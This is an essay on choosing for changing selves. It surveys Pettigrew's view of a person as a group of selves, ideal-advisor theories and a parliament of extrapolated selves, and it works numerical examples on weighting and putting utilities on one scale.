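# How to combine the preferences of possible future selves

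## The problem and a worked example

Many of the choices people make affect them later, when they may have quite different desires and beliefs. Examples include training for a career, deciding whether to have children, and fixing the terms of a pension. Decision theory studies how someone should choose given her beliefs and values, and it ordinarily starts from one set of each. The problem of choosing for changing selves is how to choose when a person has several such sets over her life, or might come to have any of several.

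A *self* is a person at one time, with the values and beliefs she holds then. A woman at 25 and the same woman at 45 are two selves but one person. A *possible future self* is a self that a person would become if events, including her own choices, went a certain way. A self's *history* is the sequence of experiences and influences that led to her values and beliefs. Two selves with the same values may have very different histories. For example, one may have reached those values by reflection and the other under pressure.

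Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) noted that a person's idea of the good at one time may radically conflict with her idea of it at another. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) explains that, in her scheme, decision theory suits the weekly shopping list well, but picking one of many identical boxes of corn flakes is too small a matter for it. A big decision is one that would irreversibly change the beliefs and desires on which the chooser would have to base it. Parenthood is the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, new parents often rebuild their core preferences and life goals around the child.

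Values also change gradually, without any major decision. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), the fullest treatment of the problem, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to charity once he retires. If he accepts, he cannot reverse the decision. He currently wants to accept, but expects that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

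### Where ordinary decision theory stops

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1: someone who thinks rain as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A *utility function* is a set of numbers that represent how strongly a self values each outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to the chooser's credence in it:

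EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s), summed over every s

Here *a* is the option, *s* is one way things might turn out, P(s | a) is her credence in *s* supposing that she takes *a*, and U(a, s) is her utility for having taken *a* if *s* is how things turn out. On the standard theory, she should take an option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a walker rates carrying an umbrella at 6 in any weather, staying dry without one at 10, and getting soaked at 1. If her credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, which is higher than the 6 for carrying it. If her credence is 0.5, the expected utility of leaving it drops to 5.5, so she should carry the umbrella.

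The U in the formula describes a person's preferences at a particular time. Which time hardly matters for a walk this afternoon, since the walker will want to stay dry just as much in two hours. It matters a great deal over twenty years, and neither of the obvious ways of handling this works well.

One way to choose is to use only the chooser's present values. A post on the Oxford University Press blog describes a hypothetical offer of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns 80. Someone who loves Disney World today and considers only that love will pay a high price for a pass they probably won't much want at 80. This case is easy, though, because one can deny that the buyer's values change at all. Pettigrew makes the point with ice cream. A man who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, but he values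 the same thing all week, the pleasure of eating, and only the source of that pleasure changes.

That analysis fails when the values themselves change. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has two job offers, one from the police and one as a conservation officer. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction, so conservation work would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplaces, and if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity much more. Police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. If she asks only how well each life would satisfy the values she would have while living it, she must join the police. Pettigrew reasonably finds this requirement too strong, since someone willing to undergo any change of values for a small gain in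 satisfaction afterwards can hardly be said to value anything now.

A sceptic may object that there is no real problem, because a person's present utilities already include whatever concern she has for her later selves. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing the values a person holds at a given time from the values she should use to decide, and he asks how to derive the second from the first. The sceptic's objection is partly about where to count the concern for later selves. However much Aneri now cares about the police officer she may become, she still has to decide how much weight to give that officer's satisfaction relative to her own, and that decision answers Pettigrew's question.

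He proposes treating a person as a group of selves. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of the same view, describes the present self as the member who has the power to decide now and will later pass it to a successor. This makes the problem one of social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. The *electorate* is the set of selves whose preferences are combined. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure for combining them into one ranking or choice, and a *weight* is the number that sets how much one self's utilities count in the total.

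### Successive selves and selves on different branches

An electorate of selves differs from an ordinary one in that some of its members may never exist. Aneri at 30, at 40 and at 50, in a life where she joins the police, are *successive* selves. If that life goes ahead, every one of them will exist, each in her turn. Aneri the seasoned police officer and Aneri the seasoned conservation officer, both at 50, stand on different *branches*, a branch being one course that events could take from now on. At most one of these two will exist. (Perhaps neither will, if she leaves both careers or dies young.)

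A conflict between successive selves resembles a conflict between generations, because both selves are real and one may lose what the other gains. Selves on different branches can't gain at each other's expense in this way, since only one of them will exist and live with the decision. The chooser doesn't know which one that will be, so her credences matter in a way they don't when she is sure how her life will go.

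Pettigrew's rule takes a weighted average of the utilities of the successive selves within each branch, then takes the expected value of those averages across branches, using the chooser's present credences. In his figures, Aneri now gives police work 3 and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change, and she will still give conservation work 5. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her later self weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α, and conservation work scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, and take the conservation job if it is more.

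Pettigrew assumes here that joining the police would certainly change her values. Suppose instead that her credence that it will is only 0.5. If she joins and her values change, the average is 10 − 7α. If she joins and they stay the same, it is 3. The expected value of joining is therefore 6.5 − 3.5α, which exceeds 5 only if α is below 3/7. Her credence measures how likely a future self is to exist, while the weight measures how much that self matters if she does, so one can favour an option while the other counts against it.

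A person's own choice can also determine which future self she becomes. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who would prefer to be unmarried if she married, and married if she did not. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* explains this pattern by supposing that marriage would give her perfectionist standards that her own marriage fails to meet, while single life would leave her with easier ones.

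### Ana's inheritance

This example leaves out that complication. Ana is 25. A relative has left her money in a trust that will pay out when she is 45, and its terms require her to commit the money now. She can divide it as she likes between a house, travel and a donation to a closed group, whose members live largely cut off from outsiders. She cannot make the division depend on how her life goes, and her choice will not affect who she becomes.

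She can foresee three selves at 45. One is a parent who wants a home for her family. Another is a traveller. The third is a recruit, who has joined the closed group and acquired her values inside it. They stand on different branches, so at most one of them will be there when the trust pays. Their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, for spending the whole sum on one thing are these:

| Self at 45 | House | Travel | Donation |
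|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Traveller | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Recruit | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total, all three** | **14** | **13** | **12** |
| **Total without the recruit** | **14** | **10** | **2** |

Utilities are linear in the share of the money spent on each option. If Ana splits the money equally between the house and travel, the parent gets a utility of 5 and the traveller gets 7.

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted sum:

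V(a) = Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a), summed over every self i in the electorate

Uᵢ(a) is the utility that self *i* assigns to option *a*, and wᵢ is that self's weight. Ana calculates V for each option and chooses the highest. If every self has a weight of 1, the house scores 10 + 4 + 0 = 14, travel 0 + 10 + 3 = 13 and the donation 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. Weights of one third would divide every total by three without changing the ranking. Because the utilities are linear, no mixture can score higher than the best single use. An even three-way split, for example, scores 13, the average of the three totals. Under this rule, Ana therefore puts everything into the house.

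Equal weights make sense if the chooser thinks the three selves are equally likely and equally important. If she thinks they are equally important but not equally likely, she can use her credences as the weights, and the sum becomes an expected utility. With credences of 0.3 for the parent, 0.5 for the traveller and 0.2 for the recruit, travel has the highest expected utility at 5.6, compared with 5.0 for the house and 2.6 for the donation.

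### What Ana has already decided

Before she adds up the columns, Ana has made choices that the arithmetic does not show. One is which selves to count. The table has no row for Ana at 25, who is doing the sum, or for Ana at 60, who may still be living in the house. It does have a row for the recruit, without which the donation's total would fall from 12 to 2. Ana may well want to exclude the recruit because of how she came by her values, but she would need a separate argument for excluding a self because of her history.

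Using the columns as they stand also assumes that a 10 from the recruit means as much as a 10 from the parent. Suppose the recruit cares 50% more about everything, so her numbers should run from 0 to 15. The donation now scores 17, travel 14.5 and the house 14, which reverses the original order. Raising her weight to 1.5 instead has exactly the same effect, so a dispute about scale can easily be mistaken for a dispute about importance.

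The result also depends on the rule for combining preferences, and addition is only one of several. Putting everything into the house gives the recruit nothing. An even split gives the parent 4, the traveller about 4.7 and the recruit about 4.3. Its total is one point lower, but someone who cares most about the worst-off self will prefer it.

Each number in the table also reflects both a value and a belief. The recruit may rate the donation at 10 because she is convinced the group feeds the hungry, while Ana at 25 thinks its leaders keep the money. If Ana is right, the recruit's 10 rests partly on a factual mistake, and Ana has to decide whose credences to use in the sum before she can tell what the recruit's values would support.

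The sum also gives each self a say over the whole inheritance on every branch, including branches where she never exists. The recruit's 10 for the donation counts even if Ana becomes a parent who has never met the group. If the trust accepted conditional instructions, Ana could choose the house if she becomes the parent, travel if she becomes the traveller, and the donation if she becomes the recruit, and whichever self she became would get her 10. The terms of the bequest rule that out, but they don't settle which branches each self should have a say over.

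Finally, Ana has done the calculation only once, at 25. At 35 she may have two children and no prospect of ever joining the group. If the trust let her revise the commitment then, she would have to decide whether the traveller and the recruit should keep their votes, and whether her 25-year-old self, who made the original plan, should still have a say.

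## Which selves count

The narrowest option is to count only the self who is choosing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit examined a view of this kind, the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims she has now. Its main rival is the self-interest theory, on which she should do whatever makes her whole life go best. Parfit noticed that the self-interest theory allows her to favour herself over others, but not to favour the present over the rest of her life. He argued that if she can reasonably ask why she should serve aims that are not hers, she can also ask why she should serve aims that are not hers now. He had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that the psychological connections between a person at different times are a matter of degree, so a much-changed later self may count almost as someone else.

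Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* (2015) defends a related position, the time-slice view. On this view, what it is rational for someone to believe or prefer at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. Her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden argues partly from puzzles about identity. If a machine made two exact copies of a traveller, the copies should be able to know what it is rational to believe without first working out which of them, if either, was the original.

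Neither view requires a person to neglect her later selves. Ana may care a great deal about the woman she will be at 45, just as she may care about a sister. The difficulty arises if she doesn't. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, and when Tuesday came he would suffer like anyone else. If only present aims count, however strange they are, he makes no mistake. Parfit's answer was a critical version of the theory, on which some aims are irrational and others may be required. We can then count the man's choice as irrational, but only by restricting what a present self may care about, and one natural restriction is that she must care about her later selves.

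Economists who study inconsistent choices face the same question. In *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) imagine a person as a hundred successive selves, the earliest of whom prefers A to B and the latest B to A. Their present rule follows the latest self's preference, on the grounds that each self is the best judge of her own well-being at her own time. A priority rule follows the earliest self's preference, provided she takes responsibility for the consequences. They find both rules arbitrary from an outside point of view. The present rule also favours a different self each time someone applies it. Fernando uses it today to commit part of his pension to charity, and at retirement he would use it again, if he could, to take the money back.

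Pettigrew objects for a different reason. A person ruled by her current self would never abandon her current values unless those values recommended it, and he thinks this makes her too parochial. He holds that Aneri must weigh how well conservation work fits her present values against how well police work would fit her later ones, which she can't do if either self dictates the outcome. A committed present-aim theorist will deny that the later fit matters in itself. The disagreement then depends on cases like the Disney World pass that becomes valid at 80, where most people think the buyer's later tastes matter whether or not she cares about them today.

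### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew considers three ways to solve the problem without combining the values of different selves. The *unchanging utility* solution applies the ice-cream analysis to every apparent change of values. To extend it to Aneri, we have to find something she values throughout, and the best candidate is something very general, namely getting what she endorses at the time. Each moment of a life is then scored by how far it gives her what she endorses at that moment, and the utility of the life is the sum of these scores.

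By this calculation, Aneri should join the police for a tiny gain in satisfaction. Pettigrew adds the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. She expects to care intensely about having written one, but only until she finishes, and the writing itself does not appeal to her. She never has what she values at the time she values it, so the sum gives her no reason to start. Pettigrew thinks writing the book is plainly rational for her, because she would spend every day working towards something she cared about. The result may well change if each of her selves scores the whole life rather than her own moment of it, but that is already a form of Pettigrew's own solution, with equal weights for every self.

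The *utility of utility* solution relies on the values a person would like to have. If she prefers to remain childless but wishes she wanted children, she should adopt a child, because adopting would give her the preferences she would rather have. Pettigrew reads Ullmann-Margalit as proposing something close to this. His first reason for rejecting it is that a person's attitudes to her values often change along with the values. A woman may approve of her contentment without children, then approve just as strongly of her devotion to her child once she is a parent. She could try to settle the matter using her preferences about those attitudes, but these may change too.

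He also sees no reason why the higher level should take priority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C can fix the conflict by giving up either belief. Likewise, the woman who wishes she wanted children could either come to want them or give up the wish.

According to the *one true utility* solution, values are really opinions about what is objectively valuable. A person's utility for an outcome is her estimate of its objective utility:

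U(a, s) = Σ P(O) × O(a, s), summed over every candidate O

Here each *O* is a utility function that she thinks might be the objectively correct one, and P(O) is her credence that it is. Pettigrew illustrates this with Effie, who is 20 and is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks the objective value of a soldier's life is equally likely to be 9 or 1, while a civilian life is worth 5 in either case. Her utility for enlisting is therefore also 5, and she is indifferent. By 30, she expects to be 90% confident of one figure or the other. If she favors 9, her utility for enlisting will be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. If she favors 1, it will be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these outcomes are equally likely, so she expects her later utility to be 5 on average. This equals her present utility, so she has no conflict to resolve.

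Fernando's case is harder because he knows in advance which way his opinion will move. On this solution he must ask whether his later opinion will be better informed, so the problem of changing selves becomes one about learning from people who disagree. Pettigrew rejects the solution because it requires an objective fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better. He does accept that some things are objectively better than others, such as a scratched finger than the end of the world. A determined objectivist could accept that there are such precise facts. She could also allow a range of correct utility functions instead of one, but then she would need some way to choose among them.

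### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of her past, present and possible future selves. This is a case of *judgement aggregation*, which climate scientists also do when they pool their forecasts of sea-level rise.

Pettigrew's argument for giving the other selves a say is partly about fairness. Suppose one member of a group must decide for everyone. If they all share the same values and differ only in their beliefs, she can ask for their opinions, revise her own and act on the result. The others can't call this unfair, because they all want their beliefs to be true and she has done her best to find the truth. But if they differ in their values and she acts only on hers, the others can fairly complain that she ignored what matters to them. Pettigrew thinks a person's other selves would have the same complaint, so his rule averages the utilities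 of all the selves but uses only the chooser's present credences.

The analogy is weakest where it relies on these complaints. Members of an ordinary group exist together and can object when someone overrides them, whereas most of Ana's possible selves will never exist. Mitrouchev and Buonomo raise a more basic doubt. They argue that economists cannot say which of a person's selves has authority until they know what makes her one person over time, and they find no consensus among philosophers on that. They expect any aggregation to fall back on rules as arbitrary as the present rule. Pettigrew can reply that the chooser needs to know only which selves to include and how much each should count, and that connections that come in degrees may be enough to settle this.

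In *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) praises the book but doubts that it can guide anyone's decisions. On Pettigrew's account, rationality places almost no limits on the weights, so Fernando can justify either choice by adjusting them. Pettigrew anticipates this objection and argues in the second part of his book that some weights are more reasonable than others. In particular, a self who is psychologically closer to the chooser should usually count for more, which favours Fernando's present wish to give to charity.

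Burri answers by reversing the case. Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but expects to prefer charity once she has retired. By the same reasoning about closeness, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better. Pettigrew's framework can accommodate that too, but Burri's point is that a chooser can add as many such considerations as she likes and the framework won't rank them. She doubts that any other work in decision theory could do much better. Her objection doesn't undermine the idea of a person as a group, but it shows how much the answer depends on the weights.

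### Idealised selves

The selves discussed so far are ones a person has been, is or might become. Many philosophers have looked instead to a self who will probably never exist, the one she would be if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. Rosati (1995) calls these accounts *Ideal Advisor* views. Henry Sidgwick suggested the idea, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed it. The adviser knows what it would be like to live each life open to the person, and what is good for the person is whatever the adviser would want her to choose. If there were only one such adviser, the electorate would again have a single member, much better informed than the present self.

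The usual reason for idealising is that desires based on ignorance lead people astray. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Any informed version of him would leave it alone.

Choices between whole ways of life are harder. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati both doubted that full information would produce a single adviser. To know what a life is like from the inside, the adviser has to live through it, at least in imagination, and doing so may change how she responds to the next one. If Ana's adviser samples the traveller's life first, she may find the parent's settled home stifling after twenty years on the road. If she starts with the parent's life, she may find the road lonely. She has the same information either way, but she may give different advice. Sobel considered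 erasing the adviser's memory after each life so that she would come to each one fresh. But she would need all the memories back to compare the lives, and her reaction to them would depend on what sort of person she was when they returned.

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that there can be many advisers even without any differences in order. His example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and cares intensely about the environment. A fully informed and coherent version of her might be a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also be a violent eco-terrorist, happy among her comrades and sure of her purpose. Each of these ideal selves develops values that Greenie already has, yet some of these selves would find others repulsive.

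Horne rejects giving priority to the ideal self who most resembles the actual Greenie. People idealise to correct their present outlook, so closeness to that outlook is a poor reason to give a self authority. The rule may also fail to select a single self, since several ideal selves could be equally close.

He then considers giving each ideal self a vote. He suspects that the extremes would tend to cancel out, leaving Greenie with one of the quieter careers, and he is fairly confident that social choice theory could provide a workable voting rule. His main objection is that the actual Greenie could hardly ever work out the result. Even if she did, it might not move her, because the winning option could have won through the votes of selves who supported it for incompatible reasons.

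Horne's own solution is modelled on trusteeship. Greenie should do what her ideal self would want her to do, where that self is the one she would choose to become if she could survey all her possible ideal selves. Like a trustee, that self governs in her interests and need not follow her present wishes. This leaves the decisive choice to the imperfect person whose judgement needed correcting. Horne replies that Greenie chooses only among selves who are already informed and coherent, so her errors can no longer do the damage they did in the petrol case. This is a good reply to the worry about ignorance, but it helps less if Greenie chooses the eco-terrorist, which Horne accepts she might. The solution also depends on there being a fact about which self she would choose.

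### A parliament of extrapolated selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson propose a parliament of simulated selves in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. The essay concerns machine ethics, where the aim is to work out what a person would want on reflection without first settling what is good. They would simulate many versions of her, which start from different times in her life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions would then sit in the parliament as advisers, voting on her choices and trading support. If different orders of experience produce different advisers, they can all have seats. The essay does not specify how many versions to simulate or which to seat.

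The essay builds on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the "CEV" in the essay's title, which proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately (Ravid, 2023), but it contains three useful terms for ways a person's extrapolated wishes may fail to give clear guidance.

*Spread* is unpredictability in what she would want. She might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. Bykvist gives an example with the same structure, in which a person would prefer to be single if married and married if single. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. It ranges from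 wishes she would agree with as soon as someone explained them to wishes she would find incomprehensible.

The terms help to distinguish problems that are easy to confuse when designing a parliament. Disagreement between advisers who heard their evidence in different orders is spread, and bargaining may be a sensible response. Bargaining does not address distance, since every member might favour something that Greenie could not understand at all. Yudkowsky's own advice for spread was more cautious than a vote. Where extrapolation could lead to several different outcomes, he wanted the AI to keep acceptable options open and not try to choose between them.

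### Near-copies

Any rule that gives each self one vote needs a way to count selves. Suppose Ana realises that she might join the closed group through either a friend or an advertisement. She now lists two recruits instead of one, on different branches but with exactly the same values as the original recruit. Neither the world nor her credence that she will end up in the group has changed.

If every self has a weight of 1, the donation rises from last place to first. The house still scores 14, travel rises from 13 to 16, and the donation rises from 12 to 22. Ana could have split one of the other selves just as easily:

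| Self split in two | House | Travel | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Parent | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| Traveller | 18 | 23 | 12 |
| Recruit | 14 | 16 | 22 |

Ana can make any of the options win by splitting the self who likes it best. Dividing by the number of selves does not prevent this. Splitting the recruit turns three selves with a weight of one third each into four with a weight of one quarter each, so the two recruits together hold half the total weight.

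The problem disappears if each self is weighted by its probability. Ana's credence of 0.2 in becoming a recruit is the sum of her credences in the two ways of becoming one. If these are 0.1 each, the recruits add 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 to the donation's score, the same as the single recruit added at 0.2 × 10. Every total stays the same, and travel still scores highest. An uneven split, such as 0.15 and 0.05, gives the same totals. If the split is even but one recruit rates the donation at 9 instead of 10, the donation's score falls only from 2.6 to 2.5.

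Pettigrew's rule has this property because it weights each branch by the chooser's credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* applies the same principle to a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, giving each theory delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Splitting a theory into two variants therefore doesn't increase its total number of delegates. Ana can still multiply each self's probability by a separate number for importance, as long as near-copies get the same number.

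Successive selves need a different remedy because they all exist if their branch comes about. Ana could count her life as a parent as one self a year or as twelve, and her choice might change what the majority of her selves prefers. Mitrouchev and Buonomo discuss a majority of 51 selves against 49, but that result is meaningful only if the hundred selves cover comparable stretches of life. Ana can avoid this problem by giving each stretch a fixed weight and dividing it among the selves she counts within it.

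Idealised selves are even harder to weight. Greenie's credence that she will ever be fully informed is close to zero, so she can't use it to divide the votes among her ideal selves. Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament would need another measure of how much each path of development should count. Without one, whoever ran the simulations could double a faction's seats by starting one more run from the following day.

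## Putting the selves on one scale and weighting them

With equal weights, Ana's totals were 14 for the house, 13 for travel and 12 for the donation. If we multiply every number in the recruit's row by three, her ratings become 0 for the house, 9 for travel and 30 for the donation. She still ranks the three uses in the same order, and the other two rows don't change. But the totals are now 14, 19 and 32, so Ana should give everything to the closed group. Ana can't determine from the recruit's preferences which of the two rows is correct.

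This happens because of how utilities get their numbers. Pettigrew sets out the standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Take the outcome a self likes least and the one she likes most, and give them any two numbers *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller. For any other outcome *o*, find the probability *p* at which she is indifferent between having *o* for certain and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. Her utility for *o* is then:

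U(o) = (1 − p) × a + p × b

The parent, for example, is indifferent between the donation and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of the house and a 0.8 chance of travel. If Ana sets *a* at 0 and *b* at 10, the parent's utility for the donation is 2. If she sets them at −100 and 100, it is −60. The two sets of numbers describe the parent equally well, since they predict the same choices between gambles.

We can replace any utility function U with αU + β, where α is positive. Changing β moves the zero point, and changing α changes the size of the unit. Pettigrew compares this to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, so it makes no sense to say that one city is four times as hot as another, but it does make sense to compare differences in temperature. Similarly, the recruit's step from travel to the donation is 7/3 times as large as her step from the house to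 travel, whether we write the steps as 7 and 3 or as 21 and 9. But we can't use her numbers alone to compare either step with one of the parent's.

To compute her sum, Ana needs a common unit but not a common zero. Adding 5 to every number in the recruit's row adds 5 to all three totals, so their order doesn't change. Pettigrew shows that the zero does matter when different options lead to different selves. If Aneri gives equal weight to her present and later selves, police work scores 6.5 and conservation work 5. Subtracting 4 from all the utilities of the police officer she would become doesn't change that self's preferences, but it lowers the score for police work to 4.5, so Aneri should take the conservation job. The subtraction affects only the score for police work because the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police.

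### Equal ranges and equal variances

Some voting rules avoid the problem by using only each self's ranking, which means ignoring how strongly she prefers one thing to another. Anyone who wants to add utilities needs a way to choose the units. The simplest is to give every self the same range, from 0 for her worst option to 1 for her best:

U*(a) = (U(a) − min U) / (max U − min U)

Another way is to give every self the same variance. Let *m* be the average of a self's utilities over the options and *s* their standard deviation, which is the square root of their average squared distance from *m*. Then:

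U*(a) = (U(a) − m) / s

The standard deviations are 4.32 for the parent, 4.11 for the traveller and 4.19 for the recruit. Tripling the recruit's numbers triples both her range and her standard deviation, so dividing by either one cancels the change and puts the house back in first place. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another method, which sets each self's best option at 1 and her average at 0. This method also favours the house, but by a small margin.

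| Scale | House | Travel | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Recruit tripled | 14 | 19 | 32 |
| Equal range | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Equal variance | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Best at 1, average at 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.21 |

Giving the selves equal ranges makes sense if their best options are equally good for them and their worst options are equally bad. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equalising variances instead, as the method that most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Equalising ranges may not do this. Suppose one self rates four options at 10, 10, 0 and 0, and another rates them at 10, 5, 5 and 0. Their ranges are the same, but the first self has more at stake on average when we choose between two of the options. The variance is half the average squared gap between the ratings of two options drawn at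 random, so equalising it gives the selves equal stakes in that sense.

Both methods depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the trust also lets Ana give the money to a developer who wants to build over the park beside the parent's home. The parent rates this at −10 and the other two selves at 0. The parent's range is now twice as wide, so on the equal-range scale her preference for the house over travel shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Travel now scores 1.8, the donation 1.6 and the house 1.4. Adding an option that nobody wants has changed the winner from the house to travel, and variance scaling also switches to travel.

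Pettigrew makes a similar objection to equal ranges, using the example of Michael, who keeps imagining ever worse horrors. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale and pushes up everything above it, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises. Pettigrew thinks it absurd that Michael could make things better for himself this way. Ana could limit herself to options she might really choose, but the developer's offer could be one of those.

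Variance scaling is also sensitive to how finely Ana divides the options. If she lists two identical houses as separate options, the traveller's standard deviation falls and the parent's rises, which is enough to put travel first. This is the near-copies problem again, with options instead of selves. Ana can fix it by counting each of the two houses as half an option, if she can tell which options are near-copies. Range scaling doesn't have this problem because a duplicate doesn't change the best or worst option.

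*Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any method that respects unanimous preferences and does not let one party dictate will sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result, and will sometimes reward a party for misreporting her utilities. The paper also describes its author's attempt, with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, to find a principled way to scale each utility function separately, and calls the attempt in a certain sense a failure.

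A more basic objection is that some selves may really care more than others. Suppose the recruit has built her life around the group, while the traveller would be mildly pleased with a trip and soon forget it. Range and variance scaling both remove this difference, as if it came only from the choice of units. That is acceptable if the aim is to give each self an equal say, as an election gives one vote to the fanatic and one to the citizen who barely cares. But if Ana wants to satisfy her future selves' desires in proportion to their strength, scaling removes the information she needs, and she has to compare those strengths directly.

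### Comparing strengths of desire

Pettigrew believes there are facts about how the utilities of different selves compare. He takes a utility to measure the strength of a desire, which shows in a person's hope, disappointment and willingness to take risks. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that someone who risks his life to get a university education must attach very high utility to it.

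Harsanyi also proposed a way to compare desires across people. Suppose Aneri knows two friends, Ben and Camille, very well. She might be able to say whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another, and at what odds she would accept a gamble between such situations. Her answers would put both friends' utilities on one scale. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think that preferences of this kind make more sense than critics have supposed, but doubt that they can provide the basis this tradition wants for comparing well-being between people. Pettigrew raises the practical worry that people face the hardest of these choices when their values are about to change a great deal, which is also when they find it hardest to imagine the later self's point of view. Someone without children may be unable to judge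 whether losing her job now would be worse than being a parent whose child has lost a job.

A later self has an advantage here because she can remember the earlier one. Jacob Ross suggested that people torn between moral theories find two outcomes on whose values the theories agree, and use them to line up the scales. Pettigrew considers doing the same for selves. Aneri, now a police officer, may say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as she ever did. But a full description of an outcome includes her career, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she used to. At most she can mean that choosing chocolate over vanilla adds as much to an outcome as it did before. That fixes the unit but not the zero, and she needs both to put her earlier and later selves on one scale.

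His own proposal asks the later self to compare a change in her values with a gap between them. She may judge, for instance, that an outcome has risen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer *x* to *y*. If U₀ is her earlier utility function and U₁ her later one, then:

U₁(o) − U₀(o) = U₀(x) − U₀(y)

Two judgements like this, about outcomes that she does not now value equally, fix both the zero and the unit of U₁. Suppose Ana at 25 rates the house at 5, travel at 8 and the donation at 3. The recruit judges that the donation has risen by as much as Ana used to prefer travel to the donation, which is 5, and that the house has fallen by as much as Ana used to prefer travel to the house, which is 3. On Ana's scale, the recruit therefore rates the donation at 8 and the house at 2. For the recruit, travel lies three tenths of the way from the house to the donation, so its rating is 3.8.

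The parent and the traveller can make the same comparisons with Ana at 25. They never meet the recruit, but all three selves remember the 25-year-old Ana, so her scale can be used for all of them. If the parent's and traveller's rows need no correction, the house scores 16, travel 13.8 and the donation 10.

Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these judgements. They don't have to measure the absolute strength of a desire or pretend that any outcome has kept its value. The weak point is that Ana needs the answers at 25, when none of these women exists. She has to predict what the recruit would remember and how the recruit would judge the change, and a convert may well misremember how much she used to care about travel. In practice, I expect a range of plausible answers, and Ana could check whether the house comes out best on all of them.

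### Reasons for unequal weights

Once the units are settled, Ana can ask how much each self should count. One reason for unequal weights is probability, which put travel first when Ana thought she was most likely to become the traveller. If her credences are instead 0.5 for the parent, 0.3 for the traveller and 0.2 for the recruit, the original scale gives these totals:

- House: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2
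- Travel: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6
- Donation: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.0

The house wins easily, and Ana can revise the weights as she learns more about how her life is likely to go. But weighting by probability doesn't remove the need for a common scale. Tripling the recruit's numbers raises the donation's score to 7.0, above the house's, even though Ana thinks she has only a one in five chance of joining the group.

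The other reasons concern how much a self matters if she exists. One is distance in time. Most people would rather have a good thing soon than late, partly because they may not live to enjoy it later. Pettigrew argues that this can only be a small part of the explanation. Suppose someone likes two blocks of chocolate exactly twice as much as one, but would take one today over two in a week. If the risk of death alone explained her choice, she would have to think she had at least an even chance of dying within the week. Plato's *Protagoras* contains a reply to the view that time itself is the reason. Socrates compares near pleasures to near objects, which look bigger than they are.

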